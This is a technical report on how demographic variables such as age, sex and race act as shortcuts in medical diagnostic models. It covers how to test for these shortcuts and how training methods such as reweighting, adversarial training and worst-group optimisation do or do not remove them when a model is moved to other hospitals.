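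### Comparing the model with demographics alone

The easiest test is to compare the main model with a demographic baseline on the same folds. The baseline needs as much tuning as the main model. In the gait audit, where a poor choice of baseline first hid the problem, Wang and colleagues tuned both the baseline and the gait model inside each fold.

The team can also add the main model's score to the baseline's inputs and measure the gain, because a high baseline does not show what the main model has learned. A main model that had learned only age would add nothing. But a small gain does not prove that the signal is weak, since the voice signal in the worked example adds only 0.043 to age alone.

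A baseline that records age too coarsely can also make a useless model look valuable. Suppose the baseline uses only whether someone is older than 62.5, the midpoint between the two groups' average ages, and has an AUROC of 0.773. A voice model that had learned people's exact ages, and nothing about Parkinson's, would raise the score to 0.856. The team would then credit the voice with a gain of 0.083 that came entirely from age.

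The team can check whether a gain could be due to chance by resampling the patients many times and recalculating both scores on each resample. Wang and colleagues did this but warn that their intervals are probably too narrow, because they did not retrain the models each time. When they trained neural networks on the same data, the AUROC varied 2.5 to 3.4 times as much between test folds as between random starting weights.

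### Two kinds of matching

Matching a test set by age removes the age difference between patients and controls, but a team can score a model on that set in two ways. Suppose the team matches each patient with a control of exactly the same age, and ages in both groups have a standard deviation of 10 years. The ordinary AUROC compares every patient with every control, including pairs such as a 60-year-old patient and a 75-year-old control. On this measure, the combined model scores 0.653. If the team compares each patient only with the matched control, the age terms cancel and the model scores 0.760.

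| Model | Original test data | Equal age distributions | Same-age pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age alone | 0.856 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Voice alone | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| Voice and age | 0.899 | 0.653 | 0.760 |

The score of 0.653 estimates how well the model would rank patients in a clinic where people with and without Parkinson's are equally old. It is lower than the score for voice alone because the age gap in such a clinic is below the break-even value of about five years. The score of 0.760 shows that the model contains information about the disease beyond age, but it does not reveal the harm the age term would do, because the models with and without age get the same score.

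The equal-distribution figure applies if the clinic will put all its patients on one list or use one cutoff for everyone, and the same-age figure applies if it will set a separate cutoff for each age. The equal-distribution figure also depends on how widely ages vary. It would be 0.714 with a standard deviation of 5 years instead of 10, so the ages in the test set should be about as spread out as those in the clinic.

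Matching can discard most of the data. In the invented dataset of 2,000 people, matching within the two age bands leaves 300 patients and 300 controls, because only 100 patients are under 60 and 200 controls are 60 or over. In a study a tenth of the size, 30 pairs would remain, and a true AUROC of 0.760 could easily be measured as anything from about 0.64 to 0.88, so the team could not distinguish it from 0.653.

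Matching patients and controls closely on age can still leave a bias. In their second gait database, Wang and colleagues formed 47 pairs of patients and controls no more than five years apart in age. The average difference was under a year, but the patient was older in 25 pairs and younger in only 4. Walking speed still differed between the matched groups, because matching on one variable does not balance the others.

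### Age bands, held-out sites and reweighting

Calculating the AUROC within age bands uses more of the data than matching and can reveal ages at which the model performs poorly. The bands have to be narrow. Among everyone aged 60 or over in the worked example, patients are still 6.5 years older than controls, and the combined model scores about 0.84. Among people in their sixties, the difference is 1.2 years and the model scores about 0.78, close to its 0.760 for people of identical age. Like the AUROC for same-age pairs, the AUROC within narrow bands does not measure how well the model ranks people of different ages.

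If the team has data from several sites, it can train on all but one, test on the site it left out, and repeat for each site. A drop in the score means something the model learned does not transfer, though the cause could be microphones, language or stage of disease rather than age. A steady score is reassuring only if the sites recruited differently. If every site had compared patients with controls 15 years younger, the combined model would score 0.899 at all of them.

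Wang and colleagues ran this test on the two usable sites in their second gait database. The gait models scored 0.748 to 0.762 on the site left out, compared with 0.545 to 0.692 for age and walking speed. A site with no controls, such as the Canadian part of the Bridge2AI voice collection, cannot be used as the test site.

Reweighting keeps everyone in the test data but gives more weight to people of the ages that are common in the target population. The team needs to know the target population's age distribution separately for people with and without the disease. Suppose it knows only that 90% of a tremor clinic's patients are 60 or over, and weights everyone in the invented dataset by age band alone. The rule that flags everyone aged 60 or over then has an AUROC of 0.669. Its AUROC in the clinic would be 0.509, because 45% of the younger patients and 50% of the older ones there have Parkinson's.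 Weighting by age alone changes the proportion of older people but leaves the proportion with Parkinson's in each age band as it was in the dataset.

This information is often hard to get. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* makes the same point about checking a whole test set for bias, which requires a good estimate of the target population's features. Reweighting also reduces precision. In the worked example, raising the controls' average age from 55 to 70 would put heavy weight on a few of the oldest, so 1,000 weighted controls would provide about as much information as 105 unweighted ones.

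### Residualisation and its errors

In a residualisation test, the team adjusts each voice feature for age, using a regression fitted only on the training folds, then retrains the model and checks whether its score drops. A drop may not mean the model was using age as a shortcut, because the adjustment can also remove real signs of disease.

In the worked example, age has no effect on the voice signal among patients or among controls. But older people in the dataset are more likely to have Parkinson's, so across the whole dataset the signal rises by 0.24 standard deviations for every 10 years of age. Subtracting this trend lowers the AUROC of the voice signal from 0.760 to 0.670. The team might conclude that the voice model relied on age, although the voice signal contained no information about age beyond what the diagnosis gives.

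Fitting the regression only to controls would avoid the error here, because their signal does not change with age. But if nearly all the controls were young, the regression would have to extrapolate to the patients' ages. Residualisation can also remove too little. Wang and colleagues note that their linear adjustment would not have fully removed any curved relation with age.

Adjusting for more variables is not necessarily safer. In *Indiscriminate adjustment for confounders is worse than you think*, Sinha and Raamana (2025) simulated data for a random forest and found that adjusting for an inappropriate variable could increase confounding bias, and that adjusting for a true confounder could also increase it in some cases. They recommend measuring the bias that remains after each set of adjustments instead of adjusting for whatever variables are available.

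### Permutation tests for confounding

Restricted permutation tests, which shuffle diagnoses only among similar people, can give some evidence of an age shortcut where an ordinary label-permutation test gives none. *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* applied one to walking data from mPower, shuffling within groups defined by sex and age. The models' AUROC was above 0.81 with the real labels and about 0.7 with the shuffled ones. From these figures, the paper estimated that the AUROC would be about 0.66 without confounding. In a matched subset, the shuffled scores centred on 0.5. Wide age bands weakened the test, and using two age groups missed much of the age signal that four revealed.

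However, the 0.7 is hard to interpret because the shuffled scores give a biased estimate of the confounder's contribution if the features also contain real signs of disease. Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues (2019) show this and correct the method in *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders*. In a linear model with standardised variables, let *a* be the effect of age on a feature, *b* the effect of age on diagnosis and *c* the effect of the disease on the feature. Age then contributes *ab* to the covariance between feature and diagnosis, but the covariance in the shuffled data averages *ab* + *cb*².

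The extra term appears because shuffling within age groups leaves most of the "patient" labels among older people, who have the disease more often. In the worked example, the voice signal would score about 0.60 on labels shuffled among people of the same age. The model would therefore appear to have learned age when it had learned only the disease. The result for the matched subset still holds, because age and diagnosis are unrelated there and *b* is zero.

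Chaibub Neto and colleagues propose checking how predictions, age and diagnosis are related in the test data. The expected pattern depends on how the team adjusted for age. If residualisation worked, predictions should not vary with age among people with the same diagnosis. If matching worked, age should not predict diagnosis, although predictions may still vary with age. In the mPower data, matching passed these checks and residualisation failed. Weighting people by their estimated chance of having Parkinson's, given their age, passed a check based on rank correlation, but more flexible tests still found a link between age and diagnosis.

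*Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* (Spisak, 2022) describes the *partial confounder test*, which does not require retraining. It tests the hypothesis that predictions are unrelated to age once the diagnosis is known. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, this is roughly equivalent to shuffling ages among the patients and, separately, among the controls. The team rejects the hypothesis if the predictions follow the real ages more closely than nearly all the shuffled ones. In the worked example, age explains 69% of the variation in the combined score within each group and none of the variation in the voice signal, so the test should flag only the combined model.

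Spisak's *full confounder test* starts from the opposite hypothesis, that age explains the entire association between the predictions and the diagnosis. A significant result means that the model has learned something besides age. *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?* used both tests on brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large health study. The combined model in the worked example should give a significant result on both, because it uses age and voice.

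A significant partial test does not prove that age is a shortcut. If older patients have more advanced Parkinson's, a model that correctly gives severe cases higher scores will also give older patients higher scores. In a large dataset, the test can also flag a dependence on age that is too small to matter. The test is most useful as a warning, and the team can then measure the size of the effect on matched data.

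### Shortcut testing

A team can also vary how much information about age a model encodes and check whether its errors change. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues did this in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023), using networks that detect pleural effusion on chest X-rays. They added a second output that predicted the patient's age, then strengthened or reversed its influence during training so that the network retained more or less information about age. They trained 125 versions, with five random starts for each of 25 settings.

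For each version, they measured how accurately a simple model could recover age from the network's internal features and how much the true and false positive rates changed with age. If the network uses age as a shortcut, versions that retain less information about age should have smaller performance gaps between older and younger patients.

The researchers repeated the experiment after removing some patients to either widen or eliminate the age difference between people with and without effusion. A negative correlation in the table means the performance gap shrank as the error in recovering age grew.

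| Training data | Age difference | Correlation between age error and performance gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.224 (p = 0.016) |
| Wider age difference | 11.2 years | −0.668 (p < 0.001) |
| Balanced ages | Close to zero | 0.116 (p = 0.218) |

The test gave the expected results for the two altered datasets. It also showed that networks with similar amounts of information about age can use it very differently, so finding age in a network's features is not enough to show that it relies on age as a shortcut. Among versions from which age could be recovered to within about nine years, performance changed by 1.6% per decade of age after training on balanced data and by 47% after training on the data with the wider age difference.

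Brown and colleagues also tested a skin-disease model that missed more cases of acne in older patients. People with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than people without it, so an age shortcut seemed likely. The correlation was −0.177 (p = 0.075), and they conclude that a shortcut was not the main cause. However, a correlation of −0.224 counted as a shortcut in the effusion model, so this is weak evidence that the two models differ. The p-value also depends on how many versions of a model a team trains, so training more versions could make a small correlation significant.

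Shortcut testing also works only with recorded demographics, enough patients of each age to measure the gaps, and training settings that vary the age information over a wide range. Brown and colleagues define a shortcut differently from this report, as an effect of the attribute that changes performance gaps without considerably improving accuracy. Their test can therefore find a shortcut within one dataset, but it does not estimate the loss of AUROC in a new population.

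Other methods check a trained model for signs of a shortcut without varying what it has learned. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) ranks the regions of an image by their importance to three networks: the model under test, a disease model trained on balanced data, and a model that predicts the demographic attribute. If the model under test relies on the same regions as the attribute predictor, and does so more than the balanced model, it may be using the attribute. This evidence is only correlational, because the disease and the attribute may affect the same region.

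Some shortcut detectors give false alarms. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 detectors on artificial data, and three reported a shortcut every time the data contained none. Requiring at least seven detectors to agree eliminated the false alarms in that experiment. A team should therefore try a detector on data known to contain no shortcut before trusting its results on a clinical model.

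### The Johns Hopkins dataset audit

A team can also look for possible shortcuts before training a diagnostic model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a tool for this from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. G-AUDIT builds on the two measures in *Data AUDIT* (2023), which covered only images. The Jerusalem Post reported on the tool in August 2026 in *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*.

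The first measure, *utility*, is how much knowing an attribute reduces uncertainty about the diagnosis. It is the mutual information between the attribute and the diagnosis, H(Y) − H(Y | A), where Y is the diagnosis, A is the attribute and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Drenkow and colleagues also adjust it for chance and the number of categories.

The second measure, *detectability*, is how well a model can predict the attribute from the image or other clinical input. People with the disease may be older than those without it, so a model could appear to detect age when it is only detecting the disease. When the disease causes the signs in the input, G-AUDIT avoids this by training separate age predictors for people with and without the disease.

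An attribute is a likely shortcut if it scores high on both measures. Drenkow and colleagues applied them to 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, with a label for whether each lesion was malignant:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
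| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image dimensions posed the greatest risks, probably because they indicate which clinic or camera produced the image. Age had about two-thirds of the utility of the year but was hard to recover from the image. That low detectability is reassuring only if the model's only input is the image. If the team gives age to an auxiliary model, the combined system can use the exact value.

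To estimate how much a shortcut could lower performance, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the images, trained models on them, and then reversed the link between mark and diagnosis in the test data. For marks about as informative as the year or the image dimensions, the AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, since the mark was perfectly detectable and its link with the diagnosis was completely reversed.

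Neither measure distinguishes a risk factor from a shortcut, which Drenkow and colleagues say requires clinical expertise. In the invented Parkinson's dataset, knowing whether someone is 60 or over has a utility of 0.40 bits before any adjustment. If the team had recruited controls of representative ages, the utility would still be 0.15 bits because Parkinson's is more common in older people, but the audit would give the team only the 0.40 figure.

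### Variables nobody recorded

Almost all these tests require the team to have recorded the variable. Suppose the online advertisement attracted graduates, education accounts for half the difference in the voice signal, and the team never asked about schooling. The voice model would score 0.760 in the original data, in same-age pairs, and after any correct adjustment for age. It would score 0.638 in a clinic where people with and without Parkinson's had similar schooling.

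Holding out a site can reveal such a problem even if nobody recorded education, but only if the link between education and diagnosis differs between sites. If every site recruited volunteers through the same advertisement, the score would stay at 0.760. The team would discover the error only by testing the model on people recruited another way, ideally patients from the clinic where doctors plan to use it.

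## Does removing the variable, or training against it, remove the shortcut?

In the worked example, deleting age from the inputs removes the age shortcut, because the voice signal contains no information about age beyond what the diagnosis gives. Real scans, slides and recordings usually contain such information, so a network can recover a deleted variable. Several training methods designed to prevent this often work on data from the hospital that supplied the training data, but the improvement does not reliably carry over to other hospitals.

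### Demographic information in images and slides

Radiologists generally cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray, but neural networks can. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict self-reported race. The networks achieved AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms, and their performance remained high on images from other hospitals.

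None of the simple explanations tested accounted for the network's ability to identify race from chest X-rays. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, and a model using age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. The network still scored above 0.95 on images shrunk to 160 by 160 pixels. In most cases, a ninth of the image was nearly as informative as the whole. A team therefore could not remove race by cropping or blurring one part of the image.

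*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports a different result for heart ultrasound. Networks predicted age and sex accurately at more than one institution, but their race predictions were less accurate and did not generalise. The race predictions seemed to rely on other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

Tissue slides also contain demographic information. Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, analysed 1.3 million slides from 257,322 patients in one New York health system. They trained separate models for each of 25 organs, leaving out organs such as the prostate and ovary when predicting sex.

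| Attribute | Mean AUROC | Range across organs | Mean fall when comparing similar diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.828 | 0.594–0.970 | 0.010 |
| Age group | 0.733 | 0.545–0.882 | 0.022 |
| Self-reported race | 0.662 | 0.526–0.793 | 0.012 |

The last column shows that differences in diagnosis explain little of the result. Training on equal numbers from each group also had little effect, lowering the means by at most 0.018. The figures for age may be slightly too high, because Chen and colleagues split the age data by case instead of by patient.

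Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn a patient's race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, so the problem extends beyond images.

### Whether a model uses the information

Brown and colleagues found with shortcut testing that a network can contain demographic information without relying on it much. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) point out that it is hard to establish whether a model uses such information, in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*.

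Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured separately whether a network encodes a patient characteristic and whether a linear classifier uses it. They used each of six networks, trained by other groups, to turn 230,697 X-rays from a Boston hospital into lists of numbers. They then trained a logistic regression on those numbers to detect each of ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs. To test whether the regression relied on a characteristic, they used residualisation to subtract the part of each number that the characteristic predicted, retrained the regression, and recorded how far its AUROC fell.

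| Attribute | AUROC for predicting the attribute | Mean fall in AUROC for the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest attribute to predict but contributed almost nothing. The size of the fall depended much less on how easily an attribute could be predicted than on how strongly it was linked to the finding in the hospital's records. The strength of that link explained about half of the variation. A model that ignores sex at this hospital might therefore rely on it in a dataset where one sex had the disease far more often.

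The procedure removes only linear information. After the subtraction, a small neural network could still predict sex with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with an AUROC of 0.91. Residualisation prevented a logistic regression from detecting these attributes, but a more flexible diagnostic model could still have used them. The fall for heart failure is also not entirely due to a shortcut, since heart failure causes some of the findings on the X-ray.

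*Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the link is strong, using skewed datasets built from brain MRI scans of people with Alzheimer's disease and healthy controls. It first confirmed that networks could identify sex and race from the scans, as measured by the F1 score. This score combines the share of a group's members that the network finds with the share of its predictions for that group that are right, and a perfect score is 1. On the dataset later used for diagnosis, the scores were 0.87 to 0.93 for sex. For race, they were 0.98 for White people and 0.77 to 0.81 for Black people, of whom the test set contained only 17.

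In the skewed training sets, most of the people with Alzheimer's were of one sex and most of the controls were of the other. The test sets had the opposite pattern. Achara and colleagues compared the resulting networks with ones trained and tested on sets with the same mix of sexes. Performance fell markedly in the skewed experiments, and fell more for people with Alzheimer's than for controls. The networks generally got better at classifying the combinations of sex and diagnosis that were common in training and worse at the rare ones, as expected if they were using sex as a shortcut.

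The evidence for race is weaker. The dataset had too few Black participants to create an equally strong skew, and the drop in performance was smaller. One of the two network designs did much worse on Black people with Alzheimer's, but this may have been because its training data included so few of them. The experiments also completely reverse the link between demographic group and diagnosis from training to testing, which is a more extreme change than most models would face when moved to a new hospital.

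Language models may also have learned links between diseases and demographic groups from the text used to pretrain them. Balancing a hospital's own records does not change what the model learned earlier, and a clinical note can mention age, sex or race in many ways. In *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing*, Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) predicted type 2 diabetes from hospital notes and matched the test patients with and without diabetes on age, gender and race. The systems based on large language models behaved inconsistently across demographic groups, even when given the patient's demographics. A smaller network built on the order of events in the notes was generally more consistent. The systems differed in many other ways, so the comparison does not show that pretraining caused the inconsistency.

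### How the methods work

**Balancing and reweighting** change the training data so that the demographic variable no longer predicts the diagnosis. A team can balance by discarding people, but matching the invented Parkinson's dataset by age band left only 600 of its 2,000 participants. Reweighting keeps everyone. Haghbin, Rashidi and colleagues (2026), in *The Voice of Equity*, describe a common version, which gives each person a weight equal to the expected frequency of their combination of group and diagnosis divided by its actual frequency:

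w(a, y) = P(a) P(y) / P(a, y)

Here *a* is the demographic group and *y* the diagnosis. Training then minimises the sum of each person's error multiplied by their weight. In the Parkinson's dataset, the weights are:

| | People | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients under 60 | 100 | 4.5 | 450 |
| Patients 60 or over | 900 | 0.61 | 550 |
| Controls under 60 | 800 | 0.56 | 450 |
| Controls 60 or over | 200 | 2.75 | 550 |

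After weighting, half of each age band has Parkinson's, so knowing the band no longer helps predict the diagnosis. But weighting also makes estimates less precise. The 100 younger patients supply 45% of the patients' total weight, and the 1,000 patients provide about as much information as 424 unweighted ones. Age differences within each band also remain.

This formula removes the real risk associated with age along with the shortcut. A team that intends to screen the general population, where the odds ratio for age is 9, could instead weight younger controls by 0.625, older controls by 2.5 and every patient by 1. That would lower the odds ratio from 36 to 9, but the team needs to know the population's true odds ratio to choose these weights.

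In the worked example, residualisation cut the voice signal's AUROC from 0.760 to 0.670 on data that still had the original age gap. In a clinic with no age gap, the residualised signal would score 0.754, close to the untouched signal and well above the model that combines voice and age, which would score 0.653. A team that judged the method by its offline score would reject it because of a drop that nearly disappears in such a clinic.

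**Adversarial training** adds a second model, the adversary, which tries to predict the demographic variable from the features inside the main network. Each training step has three parts. The network turns the recording into features, the diagnostic part and the adversary both make predictions from those features, and the software updates all three. The adversary learns to predict age better, while the network learns features that help the diagnosis and hinder the adversary. The network's objective is to minimise:

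L = L(diagnosis) − λ L(demographic)

L(diagnosis) and L(demographic) are the errors of the two predictions, and λ sets how much weight training gives to hiding the variable relative to diagnosing accurately. In practice, the software usually reverses the sign of the adversary's correction before passing it back to the network.

If age and diagnosis are correlated in the training data, removing information about age also removes some information about the disease. In the Parkinson's dataset, most of the older participants are patients, so even a perfect detector of the disease would let the adversary distinguish people under 60 from older people with an AUROC of 0.85. The objective would therefore penalise the network for detecting the disease correctly. A variant avoids this by penalising only the age information that remains among patients or among controls.

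Tohyama, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-View Echocardiographic Embedding for Accessible AI Development*, show that adversarial training can lower diagnostic performance without fully removing demographic information. They trained a network on 7,169 heart ultrasound studies with an adversary for sex and race, and raised the adversary's weight from 0 to 1. A weight of 0.1 did not significantly change how well a separate model could predict sex or race from the features. Higher weights made sex somewhat harder to predict but had no clear effect on race, and they substantially reduced diagnostic performance. Differences in performance between racial groups remained.

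**Worst-group optimisation**, often called group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), replaces the average error with the error of the group for which the model does worst. For a model with weights θ, the objective is:

minimise over θ the largest value of L_g(θ) across groups g

L_g is the average error in group g. Whether training removes the shortcut depends heavily on how the groups are chosen. The rule that flags everyone aged 60 or over is wrong for 11% of the younger people in the Parkinson's dataset and 18% of the older ones, so it looks acceptable if the groups are the two age bands. If the team also separates patients from controls, the rule is wrong for every younger patient and every older control, and training would move the model away from it.

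Teams can also leave the model unchanged and choose a separate cutoff for each group, so that it misses the same share of patients in each. To do this, they must know the patient's group when they use the model. Another approach is to create artificial training examples for rare groups, as Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) do for medical images in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*.

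### A large test on chest X-rays

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested several of these methods on six public chest X-ray datasets. They trained models mainly on MIMIC-CXR, from Boston, and used the other five datasets as external tests.

| Dataset | Location | Images | Aged 80 or over | Enlarged heart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
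| MIMIC-CXR | Boston | 357,167 | 15.1% | 14.9% |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 222,792 | 16.0% | 12.1% |
| NIH | Bethesda | 112,120 | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| SIIM | Bethesda | 11,582 | 0.9% | – |
| PadChest | Alicante | 144,478 | 22.6% | 9.5% |
| VinDr | Hanoi | 6,354 | 5.1% | 22.6% |

Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, or the absence of any finding. They compared ordinary training with five alternatives: resampling to balance the groups, worst-group optimisation, the two kinds of adversarial training, and averaging the network's weights over the course of training. They applied each to age, sex, race, and sex and race together, with 12 settings and three random starts for every combination.

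Their main measure was the *fairness gap* between two groups, such as women and men, or people aged 80 to 100 and those aged 18 to 40. For a disease, the gap is the difference in the share of people with that disease whom the model misses. For the absence of any finding, it is the difference in the share of ill people the model calls healthy. A fairness gap can come from a shortcut or from other causes, such as a disease being harder to see in one group.

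Ordinary training produced gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. For an enlarged heart, the gap between the oldest and youngest groups was about 20 points. Worst-group optimisation and adversarial training could close this gap on new images from the same hospital while keeping a similar AUROC.

The same methods also reduced gaps in skin and retinal photographs, but the original gaps varied in size. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, the share of retinal disease missed differed by 43 percentage points between people aged 60 to 80 and those aged 18 to 40. On 32,259 skin images, the gaps were under 2 points.

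Among models that predicted the absence of any finding, those with smaller fairness gaps tended to have larger differences in calibration between groups. The correlation was −0.85 for age and −0.64 for race. When a disease is more common in one group, a single score cannot have the same error rates in both groups and also mean the same risk in both, unless it is perfect. For example, if a Parkinson's test found 80% of patients and wrongly flagged 20% of controls in both age bands of the invented dataset, a positive result would mean a 95% chance of disease for an older person and a 33% chance for a younger one.

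The gains did not carry over reliably to other hospitals. Networks with a higher AUROC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUROC elsewhere, but networks that were fairer in Boston were not consistently fairer elsewhere. When the finding was fluid around the lungs and the attribute was age, the correlation between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was 0.98. When the finding was a collapsed lung and the attribute was sex and race combined, the correlation was −0.50, so networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of 16 combinations of finding and attribute, five had a negative correlation and three had a positive one below 0.5.

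Yang and colleagues then asked which network a team should choose if it had data only from its own hospital. They kept the networks whose AUROC was close to the best from ordinary training, and compared eight ways of choosing among them across 42 combinations of external dataset, finding and attribute. Choosing the network whose features contained the least demographic information gave a smaller average gap on the external datasets than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. Of the six training methods, adversarial training without the adjustment for diagnosis gave the smallest average gap.

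This is the best evidence in favour of removing demographic information, but it has limits. The paper reports p-values as small as 10⁻¹¹⁷. These appear to come from comparing 1,000 resamples of the same 42 results, so more resamples would make the p-values smaller. Only MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert record race, so at most eight of the 42 combinations involve it, and all of those come from one external hospital. The comparison also ranks networks by fairness gap, so it does not show that removing demographic information raises the AUROC in a new population.

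Kim and colleagues found a weaker connection between demographic information and unequal performance than Yang and colleagues, who found correlations of 0.59 to 0.82 between the amount of demographic information in a network and its fairness gap. In Kim's data, the AUROC for the findings differed by 0.069 on average between racial groups, but removing the linear information about race changed the overall AUROC by only 0.0015. Removing information about heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), and age together did not narrow the differences between sexes or age groups. The two results are compatible because a gap in missed cases depends on the chosen cutoff, which does not affect AUROC, and some of the training methods could change both demographic information and error rates without one causing the other.

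### Skin lesions and dementia speech

In the skin-lesion study described earlier, Raumanns and colleagues compared three ways of training a network on seven mixtures of men and women: ordinary training, adversarial training, and a method they call reinforcing. In reinforcing, the network also predicts the patient's sex, in the hope that the extra task will lead to more general features. All three methods had similar overall scores, between 0.79 and 0.85.

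When most of the training patients were men, all three training methods did better on men. When the training set was balanced or mostly female, neither ordinary training nor the reinforcing method showed a difference between the sexes, though the paper credits the reinforcing method with eliminating it. Adversarial training helped when 95% of the training patients were women and did little when most were men.

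The study design may explain why the methods had so little to remove. In every mixture, malignant and benign lesions were equally common among men and among women, so sex by itself did not predict the diagnosis. The differences came from having few examples of one sex, which hiding the patient's sex does not fix, or from lesions looking different on different skin.

None of the three methods removed the poorer performance in older patients, whichever ages dominated the training data. On two outside datasets, overall performance fell and the pattern for sex changed. Adversarial networks trained mostly on women did better on women than on men, which they had not done on the original data. Raumanns and colleagues ran no significance tests, so small differences between methods may be noise.

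Haghbin and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on speech recordings from the PREPARE competition, covering 2,058 people who were healthy, had mild cognitive impairment or had Alzheimer's disease. One of their models, SpeechCARE, combined the sound with a transcript, and the other adapted a speech recogniser called Whisper. Their main measure was the true positive rate, the share of people with a given diagnosis whom the model labels correctly, averaged over the three diagnoses. Reweighting gave the most consistent improvement:

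| Group | SpeechCARE, before | SpeechCARE, reweighted | Whisper, before | Whisper, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 80 or over | 46.2% | 59.4% | 46.5% | 55.1% |
| Women | 57.7% | 72.0% | 60.2% | 67.1% |
| Men | 57.2% | 62.1% | 60.4% | 62.3% |

Reweighting helped the oldest group, but it also helped women more than men. The difference between the sexes in SpeechCARE grew from half a point to almost ten. By the standard Haghbin and colleagues adopted, equal true positive rates, the model became less fair between the sexes even though it improved for both.

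Some of the gains were also measured on very few people. Creating artificial recordings for the oldest group raised SpeechCARE's detection of mild cognitive impairment in that group from 12.2% to 32.2%. Those percentages are consistent with a test set of about 18 people with the condition in that group, scored by five versions of the model, which would have found about six of them instead of two. An earlier paper on the same model, *National Institute on Aging PREPARE Challenge* (2025), reports that masking parts of the sound spectrum worked better than converting one speaker's voice into another's. Haghbin and colleagues found the reverse on data from the same competition, so a team could not safely rely on either paper's ranking of methods.

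No method could compensate for the lack of healthy speakers in the Mandarin recordings. These recordings were about 2% of the data, and all came from people with mild cognitive impairment, so both models learned to give nearly all Mandarin speakers that diagnosis. Reweighting cannot help because there are no healthy Mandarin speakers to weight more heavily. An adversary could hide the language, but a model still could not learn from this data how healthy Mandarin speech differs from impaired speech. Haghbin and colleagues had to bring in another collection, with 47 impaired and 40 healthy Mandarin speakers, to study this difference.

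Education was missing for 35% of participants, and the researchers estimated it from age, gender and language. Weighting people by the estimated values therefore partly means weighting them by those three variables.

### When several things change at once

In the training data, reweighting makes age and diagnosis unrelated, and adversarial training makes the network's features unrelated to age. Neither method guarantees that this will hold in another hospital, or addresses other cues.

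Suppose the Parkinson's patients made their recordings in a quiet clinic and the controls made theirs at home. Background quiet is then a third input. It averages 1 standard deviation higher in patients than in controls and is unrelated to voice and age within each group. The table shows the AUROC of three models, each using the best weights for the original data.

| Population | Voice, age and quiet | Voice and quiet | Voice alone |
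|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.928 | 0.841 | 0.760 |
| No gap in age or quiet | 0.634 | 0.691 | 0.760 |
| Patients 10 years older, gap in quiet reversed | 0.697 | 0.500 | 0.760 |

In the second population, removing age helps but recovers less than half of the loss, because the model still relies on quiet. The third population could be a health service in which people with Parkinson's record themselves at home and most others record in the clinic. Age still predicts the disease there and partly offsets the misleading effect of quiet, so removing it leaves a model that does no better than guessing.

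Real hospitals differ in many ways at once. Yang and colleagues found statistically significant differences between their X-ray datasets in the images themselves and in how common the findings were, both overall and within most demographic groups. A model that treats two groups equally at one hospital can treat them unequally at another if the change in hospital affects one group more. They express the fairness gap at the new hospital as the original gap plus the change in the first group's error rate minus the change in the second's.

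One network, trained on CheXpert to recognise X-rays with no finding, called almost the same share of ill women and ill men healthy at Stanford. In Boston, that share rose by 3.9 percentage points among women and 0.8 among men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. Adjusting the network to close the gap at Stanford could not have prevented this, because there was almost no gap to close. Yang and colleagues suggest that a team may need to know something about how the new population differs, or may need new data from the groups most affected.

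## When does keeping a demographic variable improve predictions for new patients?

Keeping a demographic variable improves predictions for new patients when its relation to the disease is close enough to the one in the training data and no other input supplies the same information. In the last population of the previous example, age still predicted the disease, so removing it from the model lowered the AUROC from 0.697 to 0.500.

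### The argument that omission does harm

Suppose a health service screens the population from the earlier recruitment example, where 0.5% of people have Parkinson's. The rate is 0.1% among those under 60 and 0.9% among those aged 60 or over. A model without age gives everyone with an ambiguous voice a risk of 0.5%, which is five times the true risk for the younger people and little more than half the true risk for the older ones. More recordings would not help, because the voice signal in this example cannot replace age.

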